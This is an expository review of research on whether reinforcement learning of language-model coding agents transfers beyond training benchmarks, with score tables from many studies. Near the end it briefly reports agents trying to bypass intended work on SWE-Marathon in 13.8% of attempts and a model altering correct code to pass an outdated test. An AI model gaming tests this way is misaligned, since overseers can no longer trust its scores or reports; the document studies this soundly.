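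Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, noticed that comparisons often give SFT one correct solution per problem while RL learns from eight attempts. When they gave SFT as many attempts as RL, about 138,000 including wrong ones, it generalised about as well. The larger collection contained more of the rare ways to solve a problem, which fits the video game results on variety. These replies suggest that SFT can generalise better than earlier comparisons indicated, but they don't show that RL generalises any worse.

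Hou and colleagues also report that RL training on maths problems alone raised a small Qwen model's average score by 8.2 points on maths benchmarks and by 10.0 points on twelve tests of other kinds of reasoning. If the twelve tests represented real work, the transfer ratio would be about 1.2 (10.0/8.2), far higher than we would expect under the pessimistic theory.

The score jumped from 9.2% to 45.7% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but barely moved on GroundCocoa, from 34.7% to 34.8%. Maths practice can't have taught the model that much general knowledge. More likely, it already knew many of the answers and learned to work through a question and state its answer in a form the grader could read. Familiarity with tests can therefore make transfer look stronger than it is, just as it can inflate a benchmark score.

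### New abilities or better odds

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) questions whether RL adds abilities at all. The paper measures pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem in one attempt (pass@1) has a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.95^128) of solving it at least once in 128 independent attempts.

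Models trained with RL beat their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its RL-trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, RL raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256).

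Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in models trained on programming problems. The coding results matter because a model can sometimes guess the answer to a maths problem but is very unlikely to pass a full set of software tests by luck. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL mostly concentrates probability on solutions that the starting model could already produce. *DeepSeekMath* had reported a similar result for its own model in 2024.

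The no-signal formula suggests that RL can't learn from a problem the model never solves, because there is no successful attempt to reinforce. Learning from a stronger model's written solutions doesn't have this limitation, and Yue and colleagues found that it raised the success rate however many attempts the model was allowed.

The improvement from RL can still be useful in practice. A user who wants one working fix benefits greatly if the chance of getting it rises from 5% to 60%, because they won't read 128 candidates to find a good one. The result also doesn't show that the improvement is limited to the training tasks. Yue and colleagues studied fairly small models that answered each question in a single turn. They suggest that RL on a larger scale, or with repeated interaction with an environment, might overcome the limit. Coding agents now train with a lot of this interaction.

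Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) show in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the limit on what a model can solve can be raised, at least for maths. They found problems that a model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they gave it teacher-written solutions to about 20 of these problems and then returned to RL. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by half a point. The result for ordinary RL confirms the original finding, and the new ideas still came from a teacher. The paper also cites work in which longer, carefully controlled RL expanded what models could solve.

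### What each view predicts

If models mainly learn the benchmark's type of task, their gains should be smaller on tasks less like the benchmark's, even when those tasks are no harder. Training on more tasks that imitate the benchmark should raise the score but lower the transfer ratio. Real work should improve more if training includes different kinds of tasks, though the score might be somewhat lower. A rival model should also be able to catch up on the benchmark after a little practice on similar tasks.

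If the shared-skills view is right, training on bug repairs will also help a model build new features or work in an unfamiliar harness. The gains need not be equal, but they should persist on tasks that look nothing like the training environments. The transfer ratio should not fall as the benchmark score rises.

Yue and colleagues' argument is compatible with either view, since RL could improve the odds of success on one type of task or on many. Their argument also implies that RL should help most with tasks that the starting model solves occasionally, and hardly at all with those it never solves. Scores on a benchmark of short repairs could then climb towards 100% while the success rate on much longer jobs barely moved.

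## Experiments that train in one environment and test in another

Outsiders don't know everything that a commercial coding model has practised, so they can't tell how much of any score comes from transfer. Researchers avoid this problem in smaller experiments by taking a model whose weights anyone can download, training it in one environment, and comparing its scores in other environments before and after the training. Most of the experiments below use shopping, household chores and puzzles, and none trains a model to repair software. This research uses "environment" more broadly, to mean a whole simulated world, such as an online shop, with hundreds or thousands of tasks.

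### One environment at a time

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, in one of five text-based environments at a time. They then tested each trained model in all five. In WebShop, the model searches an online shop for a product that fits a description. In ALFWorld, it does chores in a simulated house, and in BabyAI, it finds objects on a grid. TextCraft is a crafting game based on Minecraft. In SearchQA, the model answers questions using a search engine. The table gives the larger model's scores in per cent.

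| Trained in | Score there, before and after | Gain there | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 26.6 → 92.0 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| WebShop | 28.6 → 86.5 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| TextCraft | 33.6 → 80.9 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| BabyAI | 67.0 → 88.8 | +21.8 | −3.2 |
| SearchQA | 31.2 → 46.1 | +14.9 | +5.9 |

On average, the model gained 41.5 points where it trained and 3.4 points in other environments. If those other environments represent real work, the transfer ratio is about 0.08.

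That is far below the ratio of 1.2 that Hou and colleagues' results implied for maths practice and other kinds of reasoning. Much of the difference probably comes from the tests. Hou and colleagues' tests all consisted of questions to answer, whereas a model that moves from a simulated house to an online shop meets new commands and new kinds of information. The starting model matters too. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that identical maths training moved two models, Qwen3 and Gemma-3, in opposite directions on many other tasks.

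Some individual effects were also larger than the averages. Training in SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. In one example from Xi and colleagues, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search bar, while the trained one searched for the key details. The shared-skills theory predicts this kind of transfer.

Training in BabyAI had the opposite effect, lowering the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues think the model had learned to rely on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step. That is plausible, but the 3B model trained with the same list, and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. Its ALFWorld score fell instead, from 13.2 to 4.5. Evidently it's hard to predict which skills a given course of training will damage.

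### Adding more environments

Patel suggested that developers could widen the range of environments. To test the effect of adding a second, Xi and colleagues took 7B models that had finished training in one environment and trained them in another, covering all 20 ordered pairs. The models forgot little of the first environment, where their scores fell by 2.0 points on average. The largest drop was from 80.9 to 71.6, in TextCraft after training in SearchQA. In the second environment, the models usually scored within a few points of a model trained only there.

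Transfer barely improved, though. Averaged over the 20 pairs, the models gained 3.8 points in the three environments they had never trained in, compared with 3.4 points after training in a single environment. The order of training sometimes made a bigger difference. A model trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 24.1 in ALFWorld, while one trained in the reverse order scored 14.1. Training on a mixture of all five environments worked about as well as training in them one after another, but it left no unseen environment in which to measure transfer.

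Studies with many more than two environments are more encouraging. In *Agent-World* (2026), training with up to 1,978 environments raised the average score on four tests of tool use from 18.4% to 38.5%. The score rose steeply up to about 500 environments and more slowly after that. In all 21 settings measured in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adding environments helped most, followed by adding tasks and then adding attempts.

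These results support Patel's remedy, but they don't show why it works. The model may have learned something more general, or a larger collection of environments may be more likely to include something close to the test. *Agent-World* attributes the early gains to better coverage of important interaction patterns. If coverage explains most of the gains, developers will still have to build environments for each new kind of work.

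### What makes an environment transfer better

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied which properties of a training environment help or harm performance in other environments. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B in WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (a simulated laboratory) and Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle on a grid). The model could do almost nothing in SciWorld at first, so they gave it some supervised fine-tuning before RL. The gains and changes below are in percentage points.

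| Trained in | Gain there | Average change in the other three | Characters the model reads per step | Steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | +20.2 | −2.2 | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | +35.7 | −3.7 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | +28.7 | −4.7 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | −6.7 | 1,572 | 42.0 |

All 12 scores outside the training environment fell. Transfer was worse than Xi and colleagues found, and the models came from a different family, so weak transfer isn't limited to Qwen models.

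Liu and colleagues think a training environment protects a model's other skills when the model has to read a lot of information at each step and the tasks require a lot of planning. They measured planning by the length of attempts, counting each failure as the maximum of 50 steps. SciWorld and Sokoban score fairly high on both measures, while WebShop needs less planning and ALFWorld gives the model much less to read. With two factors and only four environments, many other explanations would fit equally well, and the researchers call the evidence indicative.

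An alternative explanation is that the more a model improves in its training environment, the more it loses in others. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained the model in Sokoban for twice as long. Its gain there rose to 68.4 points, more than the gain in ALFWorld, but its average loss in other environments was only 4.7 points.

They also ran a more direct test, adding irrelevant text to what the model read in half of its training attempts. For example, a kitchen in ALFWorld might contain a monitor showing a shopping page. The additions raised 11 of 15 scores in unseen environments, and the average change over all 15 was +2.8 points. The model trained in WebShop benefited most. Its ALFWorld score rose from 17.0 to 25.8, although its gain in WebShop itself fell from 28.7 to 27.7 points. Having to pick out the relevant text during training does seem to help the learned skills transfer to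 other environments.

Training tasks don't have to look like the target task to prepare a model for it, at least when they demand the same skill. Training in Sokoban led to a SciWorld score of 13.0, compared with 10.0 after training in ALFWorld, even though ALFWorld and SciWorld involve much the same handling of objects. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained models to search through simple, template-generated articles about invented worlds. The models improved on real search benchmarks, and on newer ones they often did better than models trained on real data.

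Two training choices also made a large difference. The first was fine-tuning before RL, which helped the model keep the skills the fine-tuning covered but made it more likely to lose others. After RL in Sokoban, the WebShop score fell from 34.4 to 15.0 in a model without this fine-tuning, but only from 38.3 to 34.0 in a model with it. The fine-tuning did not cover Sokoban, however. After RL in WebShop, the fine-tuned model's Sokoban score dropped from 14.1 to 9.0, while the other model's barely changed (12.5 before and 12.8 after).

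The other choice was whether to let the model reason step by step before acting. In the version without fine-tuning, of two models trained in ALFWorld, the one without such reasoning scored 77.0% there and the one with it scored 73.0%. In WebShop, the first scored 0.8% and the second 15.2%. A developer choosing by ALFWorld score would pick the model that did much worse in WebShop.

### Unseen problems of a familiar kind

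Researchers usually guard against memorised answers by splitting a collection of problems in two, training on one part and testing on the other. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, asked how much this tells us about a model trained by RL. They trained one copy of a model on the training set and another on the test set itself, then compared their scores on the test set. They call the difference the Oracle Performance Gap (OPG):

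OPG = (score after training on the test set − score after training on the training set) / score after training on the test set

On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the 7B version of Qwen2.5 scored 68.80% before RL, 74.04% after RL on the training set, and 74.00% after RL on the test set. The OPG is (74.00 − 74.04) / 74.00, or about −0.05%, so training on the test questions gave no advantage over training on the training set.

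This is partly good news, because the model trained on the test set evidently hadn't memorised the answers. It is also less surprising than it looks. RL reinforces solutions that the model already sometimes finds, so even the copy trained on the test set failed 26% of its problems. Chen and colleagues contrast RL with supervised fine-tuning, where the model scored 64.2% after training on the test set and 42.0% after training on worked solutions to the training set. Both scores are below the untrained model's 68.8%, so the contrast may mostly reflect fine-tuning that went badly.

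The five-point gain could come from better mathematical reasoning in general or from familiarity with the kind of problem in MATH. Either would raise the score on new problems from the same collection, so testing on them can't distinguish the two explanations.

When Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model only on WebShop's easy tasks, its score on the hard ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%. Testing only in WebShop would therefore have suggested excellent generalisation, but training on the full range of WebShop tasks raised scores in other environments by less than five points on average.

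Sarangi and Salam (2025) found an even sharper contrast in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*. They trained the 7B Qwen2.5 on stories that test whether a reader can track what each character believes. One collection, HiToM, has questions of increasing depth, and they left the deepest out of training. These have the form "A believes that B believes that C believes that D thinks". The trained model's accuracy on these unseen questions rose from 34.2% to 94.2%, higher than its 73.3% on the simplest questions. On OpenToM, a separate test of the same ability, its accuracy rose only from 59.2% to 59.9%. Sarangi and Salam suspect that the model had found patterns in the templates used to build HiToM's stories.

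Even a change in the form of the answer could keep a model from showing what it had learned. Training on yes-or-no questions about a set of conversations raised accuracy on such questions from 27.0% to 91.5%. On questions about the same conversations that required a list of characters, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 40.9%.

The same reasoning applies to a coding model that does well on SWE-bench after training on thousands of pull requests from other projects. Repairing similar bugs in new projects is a real skill, but the score is weak evidence of how well the model does other kinds of programming.

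### Changing the problems

Chen and colleagues then changed the problems in three ways, and the strength of the results varied. First, they sorted MATH problems into five levels of difficulty and trained a model on each. The 7B model trained on the easiest level scored 52.0% on the hardest, the same as before training. The one trained on the hardest level scored 64.0%, but it had trained on the same problems it was tested on. On a separate test set, the two models scored nearly the same on the hardest level, 50.0% and 52.5%. The difference was clearer for the 3B models, which scored 32.5% and 47.5%.

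For the second change, they trained models on 2,000 very similar problems and tested them on five groups of problems that were progressively less like the training set. The 7B model's gain over its untrained version shrank from 7.25 points on the most similar group to 6.5, 5.0 and 1.25, and became a loss of 2.5 points on the least similar. Each group had only 80 problems, so the final loss amounts to about two problems and could be chance. The steady decline is more convincing, and the 3B model showed it too.

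*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) reports a similar decline in generated decision tasks. Training raised scores by 0.63 on unseen but related types of task, but by only 0.24 and 0.16 on two groups of tasks that changed the structure of the decision or limited how far the model could probe. In *SEAL* (2026), ordinary RL raised scores on the tool-use benchmark it targeted by 3.5 to 16.75 points, depending on the model, but changed the average scores on other tool-use tests by only about one point.

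In their last change, Chen and colleagues added false premises to problems. In one, the model had to add and subtract before multiplying and dividing to find the value of (3x − 2)/(x − 2) at x = 0. The answer under that rule is 3, but the model followed the usual order and answered 1. The 7B model's accuracy was 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on altered ones. The experiment does not show that RL caused the drop, because the researchers report no score on the altered problems for the untrained model, which may have ignored the false premises just as often.

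### Had Qwen2.5 already seen the questions?

One objection to the OPG result is that Qwen2.5's pre-training data may have included both halves of MATH. Neither half would then be unseen, and it would hardly matter which one the researchers used for RL.

There are good grounds for this suspicion. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used subset of MATH, and asked them to continue. The maths-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, the general Qwen2.5-7B in 21.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B in 3.8%. All three scored zero on a newer set of problems, published after Qwen2.5 was released.

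This may explain a 2025 finding that Qwen models improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues reproduced the result with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but Llama gained little or got worse. They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and on these only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

Their explanation is based on the limit GRPO puts on each update. With a typical setting, the training objective stops rewarding increases in a word's probability once it has grown by a fifth. For a word that already has a probability of 0.85, that limit would be 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the limit has no effect. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write, which raises the score if that is a memorised answer.

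Some researchers dispute this account. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), some blame memorised problems, others the update limit by itself, and others flaws in how the experiments measured progress. The paper concludes from the conflicting findings that researchers understand little about this kind of training. Whatever the reason, Qwen does seem unusually easy to improve. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey by Gupta and Joshi (2026), cites an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B's training collapsed when the rewards were reversed for 30% of questions.

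Chen and colleagues respond to the objection by arguing that leaked questions can't be the cause, because the trained models clearly beat the untrained one. This is unconvincing, since Wu and colleagues' models also improved on problems they had probably memorised. Their better answer is that the result holds for other models and subjects. Llama-3-8B scored 43.75% on MATH after RL on the training set and 43.82% after RL on the test set. The gap was also about 1% or less on three collections of medical, logical and general-knowledge questions. So contamination probably isn't the main reason for the small OPG, though it makes any single Qwen score on MATH hard to interpret.

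The doubt also applies to Wang and Heckel's experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because their split-half check can't detect whether both halves of a benchmark were in the model's pre-training data. It applies less to Xi and colleagues' main finding, since memorised tasks would not easily explain why training in one environment helped so little in the others.

### From small worlds to coding models

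The models in these experiments mostly have 3 billion to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading coding models. A larger model starts with more skills and may need only a little practice to apply them in a new environment. Xi and colleagues tested two sizes and found nearly the same average gains in environments the models weren't trained in (3.3 and 3.4 points), but the two sizes cover a very narrow range.

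The training was also much narrower than any model developer's. A model whose RL training takes place entirely in a simulated house is likely to specialise in that setting, whereas Qwen3-Coder-Next was trained on many projects and several kinds of work. The low transfer ratios are therefore better treated as evidence of the risks of narrow training than as an estimate for commercial models.

Skills may transfer better between programming tasks than between these small environments. Coding environments should do well on both of the properties that Liu and colleagues favour, because a repository contains a lot of irrelevant text and a repair can take many steps. Different programming tasks also have more in common than tasks in a kitchen and a shop, since they often involve the same languages, tools and commands. Chen and colleagues list code generation among the areas where their findings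 may not hold.

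## Experiments on coding tasks: what carries over to new benchmarks

In experiments with smaller models, practising bug repair often hasn't made a model better at writing tests or building libraries. This suggests that skills often don't transfer well between programming tasks.

### From bug repair to other programming

*HYBRID-GYM* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several collections of training tasks on three kinds of work. SWE-bench Verified covers bug repair. SWT-Bench gives the model a bug report and asks for a test that fails on the faulty code and passes on the repaired code. Commit-0 asks it to build a whole software library. The last two matter because, in a study the paper cites, more than 70% of people's requests to coding agents were for something other than resolving an issue.

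The table gives scores in per cent for a version of Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters.

| Training tasks | Repositories | Bug repair | Test writing | Library building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 7.0 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| SWE-Gym | 11 | 20.6 | 2.8 | 9.6 |
| R2E-Gym | 10 | 34.4 | 4.4 | 11.6 |
| SWE-smith | 128 | 40.2 | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| Hybrid-Gym | 762 | 32.4 | 16.9 | 13.5 |

SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith all consist of bug-repair tasks. Training on SWE-smith raised the repair score by 33.2 points, but raised test writing by only 1.6 and library building by 4.0 (transfer ratios of about 0.05 and 0.12). Training on SWE-Gym or R2E-Gym made the model worse at writing tests, plausibly because a model trained only on repairs tends to answer any bug report with a repair.

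Xie and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts by stronger models, not RL, so their results show what practice on benchmark-like tasks can do but are only indirect evidence about RL. The collections also differed in size, from 491 attempts for SWE-Gym to 5,016 for SWE-smith, and probably in quality. The choice of teacher model can matter a great deal. OpenAI's o3-mini often reasons in one turn and acts in the next, and a model trained on its attempts ended up reasoning without acting at all.

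As a remedy, Xie and colleagues tried to teach the shared skills directly. In successful attempts at all three benchmarks, they found that about 70% of the steps were reasoning, exploring the repository or writing code. None of these steps requires a working installation of the software, which is the expensive part of making an environment. The researchers built four exercises around these steps. In three, the model searches a repository for a function that fits a description, the code behind a reported issue, or everything a given function calls, and leaves a comment in the right place. In the fourth, it rewrites a function whose body the researchers have removed.

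After this training, the model did much better at repairing bugs and writing tests, although the training included neither task. This is good evidence for the shared-skills theory. But the researchers designed the exercises by studying the same benchmarks on which they reported scores, so the remedy is also benchmark-targeted training, though a broader form of it.

Smaller experiments, scored on 50 of the easier SWE-bench tasks, suggest what a training task must share with the test. The search exercise lost most of its benefit when the model stated its plan in a message instead of writing it to a file. Single-file programming puzzles helped little, even when the researchers placed them inside a dummy repository. Training on 500 examples from 500 repositories worked better than training on 500 examples from seven. Practising on SWE-bench's own 12 repositories brought no extra benefit, so familiarity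 with particular projects seems to matter less than one might expect.

Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig (2025), in *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments*, had already reported that models trained on repairs did poorly at other programming. To address this, they had language models invent whole projects with tasks and tests. The full collection includes test writing and library building, so its good results on those benchmarks mainly show that models learn what they practise. According to Xie and colleagues, a small model's score (7 billion parameters) on SWE-bench Verified rose from 1.8% to 8.6% after training on the general project work alone, and to 17.0% after training that also included tasks like those in the three benchmarks.

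### Newer issues, other languages and other harnesses

*Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did use RL, and tested less drastic changes of task. The team, at Moonshot AI, trained a 72-billion-parameter model to follow a fixed procedure. Each step, such as finding the relevant file or editing it, was a single question and answer. In RL, an attempt earned a reward of 1 if it passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. The team then moved the model to SWE-agent, a harness in which the model chooses its own commands over many turns.

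Without further training, the RL version did worse in SWE-agent than the version saved just before RL. The team suspects that the model had overfitted to the question-and-answer format. But after fine-tuning on 100 example attempts, the RL version matched the best score the original base model reached with 5,016. RL was not the main cause of this head start, since a version with no RL but with extra pre-training on about 150 billion tokens of mostly GitHub data did about as well when both were fine-tuned on 200 examples.

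The team also tested the models on 300 newer issues, from October 2024 to March 2025, and on 300 tasks in nine other programming languages. The RL version beat the base model on both sets when the models had seen few examples of work in SWE-agent, but its lead shrank as they saw more. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a similar pattern with multiple-choice questions, where a little practice let older models catch up. Both coding test sets also consist of issues to resolve, so they don't test whether the skill helps with other kinds of work.

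A gain measured in one harness can disappear in another. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev scored 3.4 points higher than the model it was built from when both ran in Claude Code, the harness KAT-Coder's developer uses to report results. In another harness, OpenHands, it scored 0.4 points lower. *LEGO-RL* doesn't identify the cause. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* warns that a model trained in one harness may learn that harness's conventions, and recommends training in several. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that its model's abilities carry over well between harnesses, and attributes this to varied training data.

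These differences make small improvements hard to interpret. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026), RL added only 0.48 or 0.77 points to the average score, depending on how the algorithm compared attempts, while the best and worst harnesses were 7.13 points apart.

### Reinforcement learning on 1,700 expert-written tasks

In October 2026, Sushant Mehta, Logan Ritchie and Edwin Chen reported much better transfer in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They work at Surge AI, which sells training tasks to AI developers. They gave Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, one pass of RL over 1,700 expert-written tasks.

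In 1,000 of the tasks, the model changes a real repository, and fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests grade the result, as in SWE-bench. In the other 700, it has to produce something in a command-line environment, as in Terminal-Bench. The instructions for the repository tasks are unusually detailed and list edge cases, output formats and what must not change.

The reward combines partial credit with a strict penalty:

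reward = share of requested checks passed × (1 if all existing behaviour still works, otherwise 0)

Suppose a task has 12 checks of the requested change and 100 pass-to-pass tests. An attempt that passes 3 of the 12 checks and breaks nothing earns 0.25, and one that passes 11 earns 0.92. An attempt that passes all 12 but breaks one existing test earns 0, which stops the model from gaining credit for new features by breaking old ones. An ordinary pass-or-fail reward would give all three attempts 0, so the model would learn nothing from them. The command-line tasks have no pass-to-pass tests, so only the first part of the formula applies.

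The researchers then compared the model's scores on six benchmarks before and after training. One was the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench with tasks that might take a professional hours or days (Deng and Da, 2025). The last column of the table gives the 95% confidence interval for the gain, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | What it asks for | Tasks | Score before and after | Interval for the gain |
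|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Issue repairs that span several files | 731 | 60.1 → 64.8 | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | New features in 91 repositories and five languages | 113 | 31.0 → 43.4 | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Hard command-line tasks | 89 | 67.4 → 82.0 | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder and longer tasks, with internet access | 74 | 1.4 → 12.1 | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | A corrected version of Terminal-Bench 3 | 66 | 0.0 → 7.6 | 0.6 to 16.5 |
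| SWE-Marathon | Complete systems that take many hours to build | 20 | 5.0 → 25.0 | −3.2 to 42.3 |

The model improved least on SWE-Bench Pro, which has the same format as the repository tasks used in training. It improved by 12.4 points on DeepSWE, about 2.6 times as much, even though DeepSWE requires much larger changes, with reference solutions that add 668 lines on average. This suggests that the model did not mainly learn the format of its training tasks, since the gains should then have been smaller on benchmarks less like them. The exact ratio doesn't mean much, because the model already solved 60% of SWE-Bench Pro before training, and unfair tests may put some of the remaining tasks out of reach.

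The researchers also ruled out some common causes of inflated benchmark scores. They collected the training tasks before the release of DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 and SWE-Marathon, and found no overlap between the tasks and any of the six benchmarks. They did not tune training settings on any benchmark, and they decided in advance to report the final checkpoint. The model had not trained in the harnesses used for Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Marathon, so its gains carried over to new harnesses, unlike KAT-Coder's.

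### How the model's work changed

Before training, the model's failures on DeepSWE were mostly near misses. The median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature, and 84% of failed attempts broke no existing test. The researchers read attempts at the same tasks from before and after training and identified four shortcomings of the original model that the trained model didn't have.

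One was losing track of a requirement. A task in FastAPI, a framework for building web services, listed 20 requirements. The eighteenth was a tracking component with two methods, `get_stats()` and `reset_stats()`. The original model wrote both functions but put them outside the component. It passed 121 of 137 tests, and the other 16 failed because they called the functions on the component, as the instructions specified. The trained model put them inside the component and passed all 137. Assuming neither attempt broke anything else, the training reward would have been 0.88 for the first and 1 for the second.

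The original model also tested its work too narrowly. When asked to support default values in both named and unnamed functions, it handled and tested only unnamed ones. It sometimes broke things it had been told to keep. In one task, it stopped web pages from shifting as they loaded partly by deleting two components. When it had no reference answer, it could build a test on its own mistake. It mistakenly treated a two-dimensional mathematical problem as one-dimensional, then checked its solution against data based on the same assumption.

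The reward discourages each of these habits, and the penalty for breaking existing behaviour addresses a problem fairly close to the one in Sutskever's example. A fix that brings back an old bug would earn nothing if a test covers that bug. But each training task still consists of a single request.

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen conclude that the model learned to finish its work properly, and that it already had most of the knowledge it needed. This fits Yue and colleagues' argument that RL mainly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach. Their conclusion would also explain why the benefit was so broad, since checking the instructions again before declaring the work done helps with almost any task.

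### How much weight the result can bear

Each score for the trained model comes from one attempt per task, after one training run. The intervals for SWE-Bench Pro, DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon all include zero, but the pooled evidence is stronger. If training had no effect, an improvement as large as the one across all five independent sets of tasks (counting Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 as one) would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. For the three sets released after the training tasks were collected, the probability is about four in a thousand. These calculations account for random variation in the test results but not between training runs, which could be measured only by repeating the training.

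Two of the "before" scores came from other organisations. The published DeepSWE score for the original model was 31.0%, but the researchers got only 26.5% when they ran it themselves in the same harness. They conservatively used the higher figure, which makes their gain look smaller. They did not run the original model on Terminal-Bench 2.1 themselves, so some of the 14.6-point gain there could reflect differences in equipment. Anthropic found that changing only the computing resources moved a score on an earlier version of that benchmark by 6 points. Without the two benchmarks that rely on outside scores, the pooled result is weaker but still statistically significant (p = 0.02).

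The increase from 5% to 25% on SWE-Marathon means going from one solved task to five. The tasks are so large that attempts used 27.2 million tokens on average in the tests for *SWE-Marathon* (2026). Agents tried to bypass the intended work in 13.8% of those attempts. The benchmark has several layers of checks against this, but a single undetected cheat would raise the score by five percentage points.

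The examples of better working habits also favor the trained model, because the researchers chose them from tasks that it passed and the original model failed. They don't show how often the trained model still leaves out a requirement, and it fails more than half of the DeepSWE tasks.

Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that expert-written tasks are worth buying. The experiment doesn't show that, because the researchers didn't train a second copy of the model on 1,700 ordinary pull requests. Cheaper tasks with the same reward might have worked as well.

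The most important limitation of these experiments for explaining the gap between benchmarks and real work is that they measure only benchmark scores. In all six benchmarks, as in the training tasks, the model receives a written task, works alone and submits a result to an automatic grader. If the model learned to treat its instructions as a complete checklist, that would help on all six benchmarks but might help much less when a user types one vague sentence. The results are good evidence that models learn more than the format of a particular benchmark, but they don't show whether the improvement extends to work that doesn't look like a benchmark.

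### Office work that improved coding

Surge AI has also reported that training on non-coding tasks improved a model's coding scores. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model with 122 billion parameters, on 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars and web research, none of which were software engineering tasks. The model's score on unseen tasks of the same kind rose from 10.0% to 27.5%. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%, about a third as many percentage points, and its score on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 44.9% to 47.7%.

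Training also changed how the model worked on code. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, compared its attempts at the 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks before and after training. After training, it ran a standard test program in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5%, and added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416. In one task, the original model correctly preserved special characters in some text, then changed its code back to satisfy an outdated test that expected the old behaviour. The trained model identified the test as outdated. The original model's mistake is a small example of the loop that Sutskever described.

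It isn't clear that RL caused the improvement, however. The model rarely completed the office tasks at first, so the researchers began with supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6. This may have taught the model to check its work as Kimi does, and the researchers didn't measure the effects of the two stages separately. The reward also gave low-scoring attempts some credit for using several tools and finishing normally, which could have made the model more persistent without making it more skilful. Although the tasks contained no software engineering, some involved typing commands in a terminal.

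An earlier experiment avoids the first of these problems by using RL alone. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained the model GLM 4.6 on 1,000 customer-support tasks at a fictional seller of computer parts. Its success rate on unseen support tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. On Toolathlon, a benchmark that covers 32 software applications, its average over three runs rose from 18.8% to 25.6%, a transfer ratio of about 0.6. The researchers didn't test the model on bug repair, so the experiment is evidence of transfer between kinds of office work and supports the coding result only by analogy.

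### What could reconcile the results

The variety of the training tasks is the best-supported explanation for the difference. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, training on tasks from 10 or 11 repositories made test writing worse, while 128 repositories improved it slightly and 762 improved it most. Those collections differed in other ways, but variety also helped in the experiment that compared 500 examples from 500 repositories with 500 of the same type from seven. In the office experiment, 363 tasks in 27 categories were enough for some transfer. A second pass over the same tasks did not improve the model further and a third made it worse, which suggests that new tasks would have helped more than extra practice.

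Reward design affects how much a model learns. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, trained several copies of one model to build web applications, changing only the feedback. The model passed 26.85% of tests on the main benchmark before RL and 27.00% after RL with an all-or-nothing reward. A graded reward raised this to 33.00%. Adding information about which parts of the code had caused each fault raised it to 41.25%.

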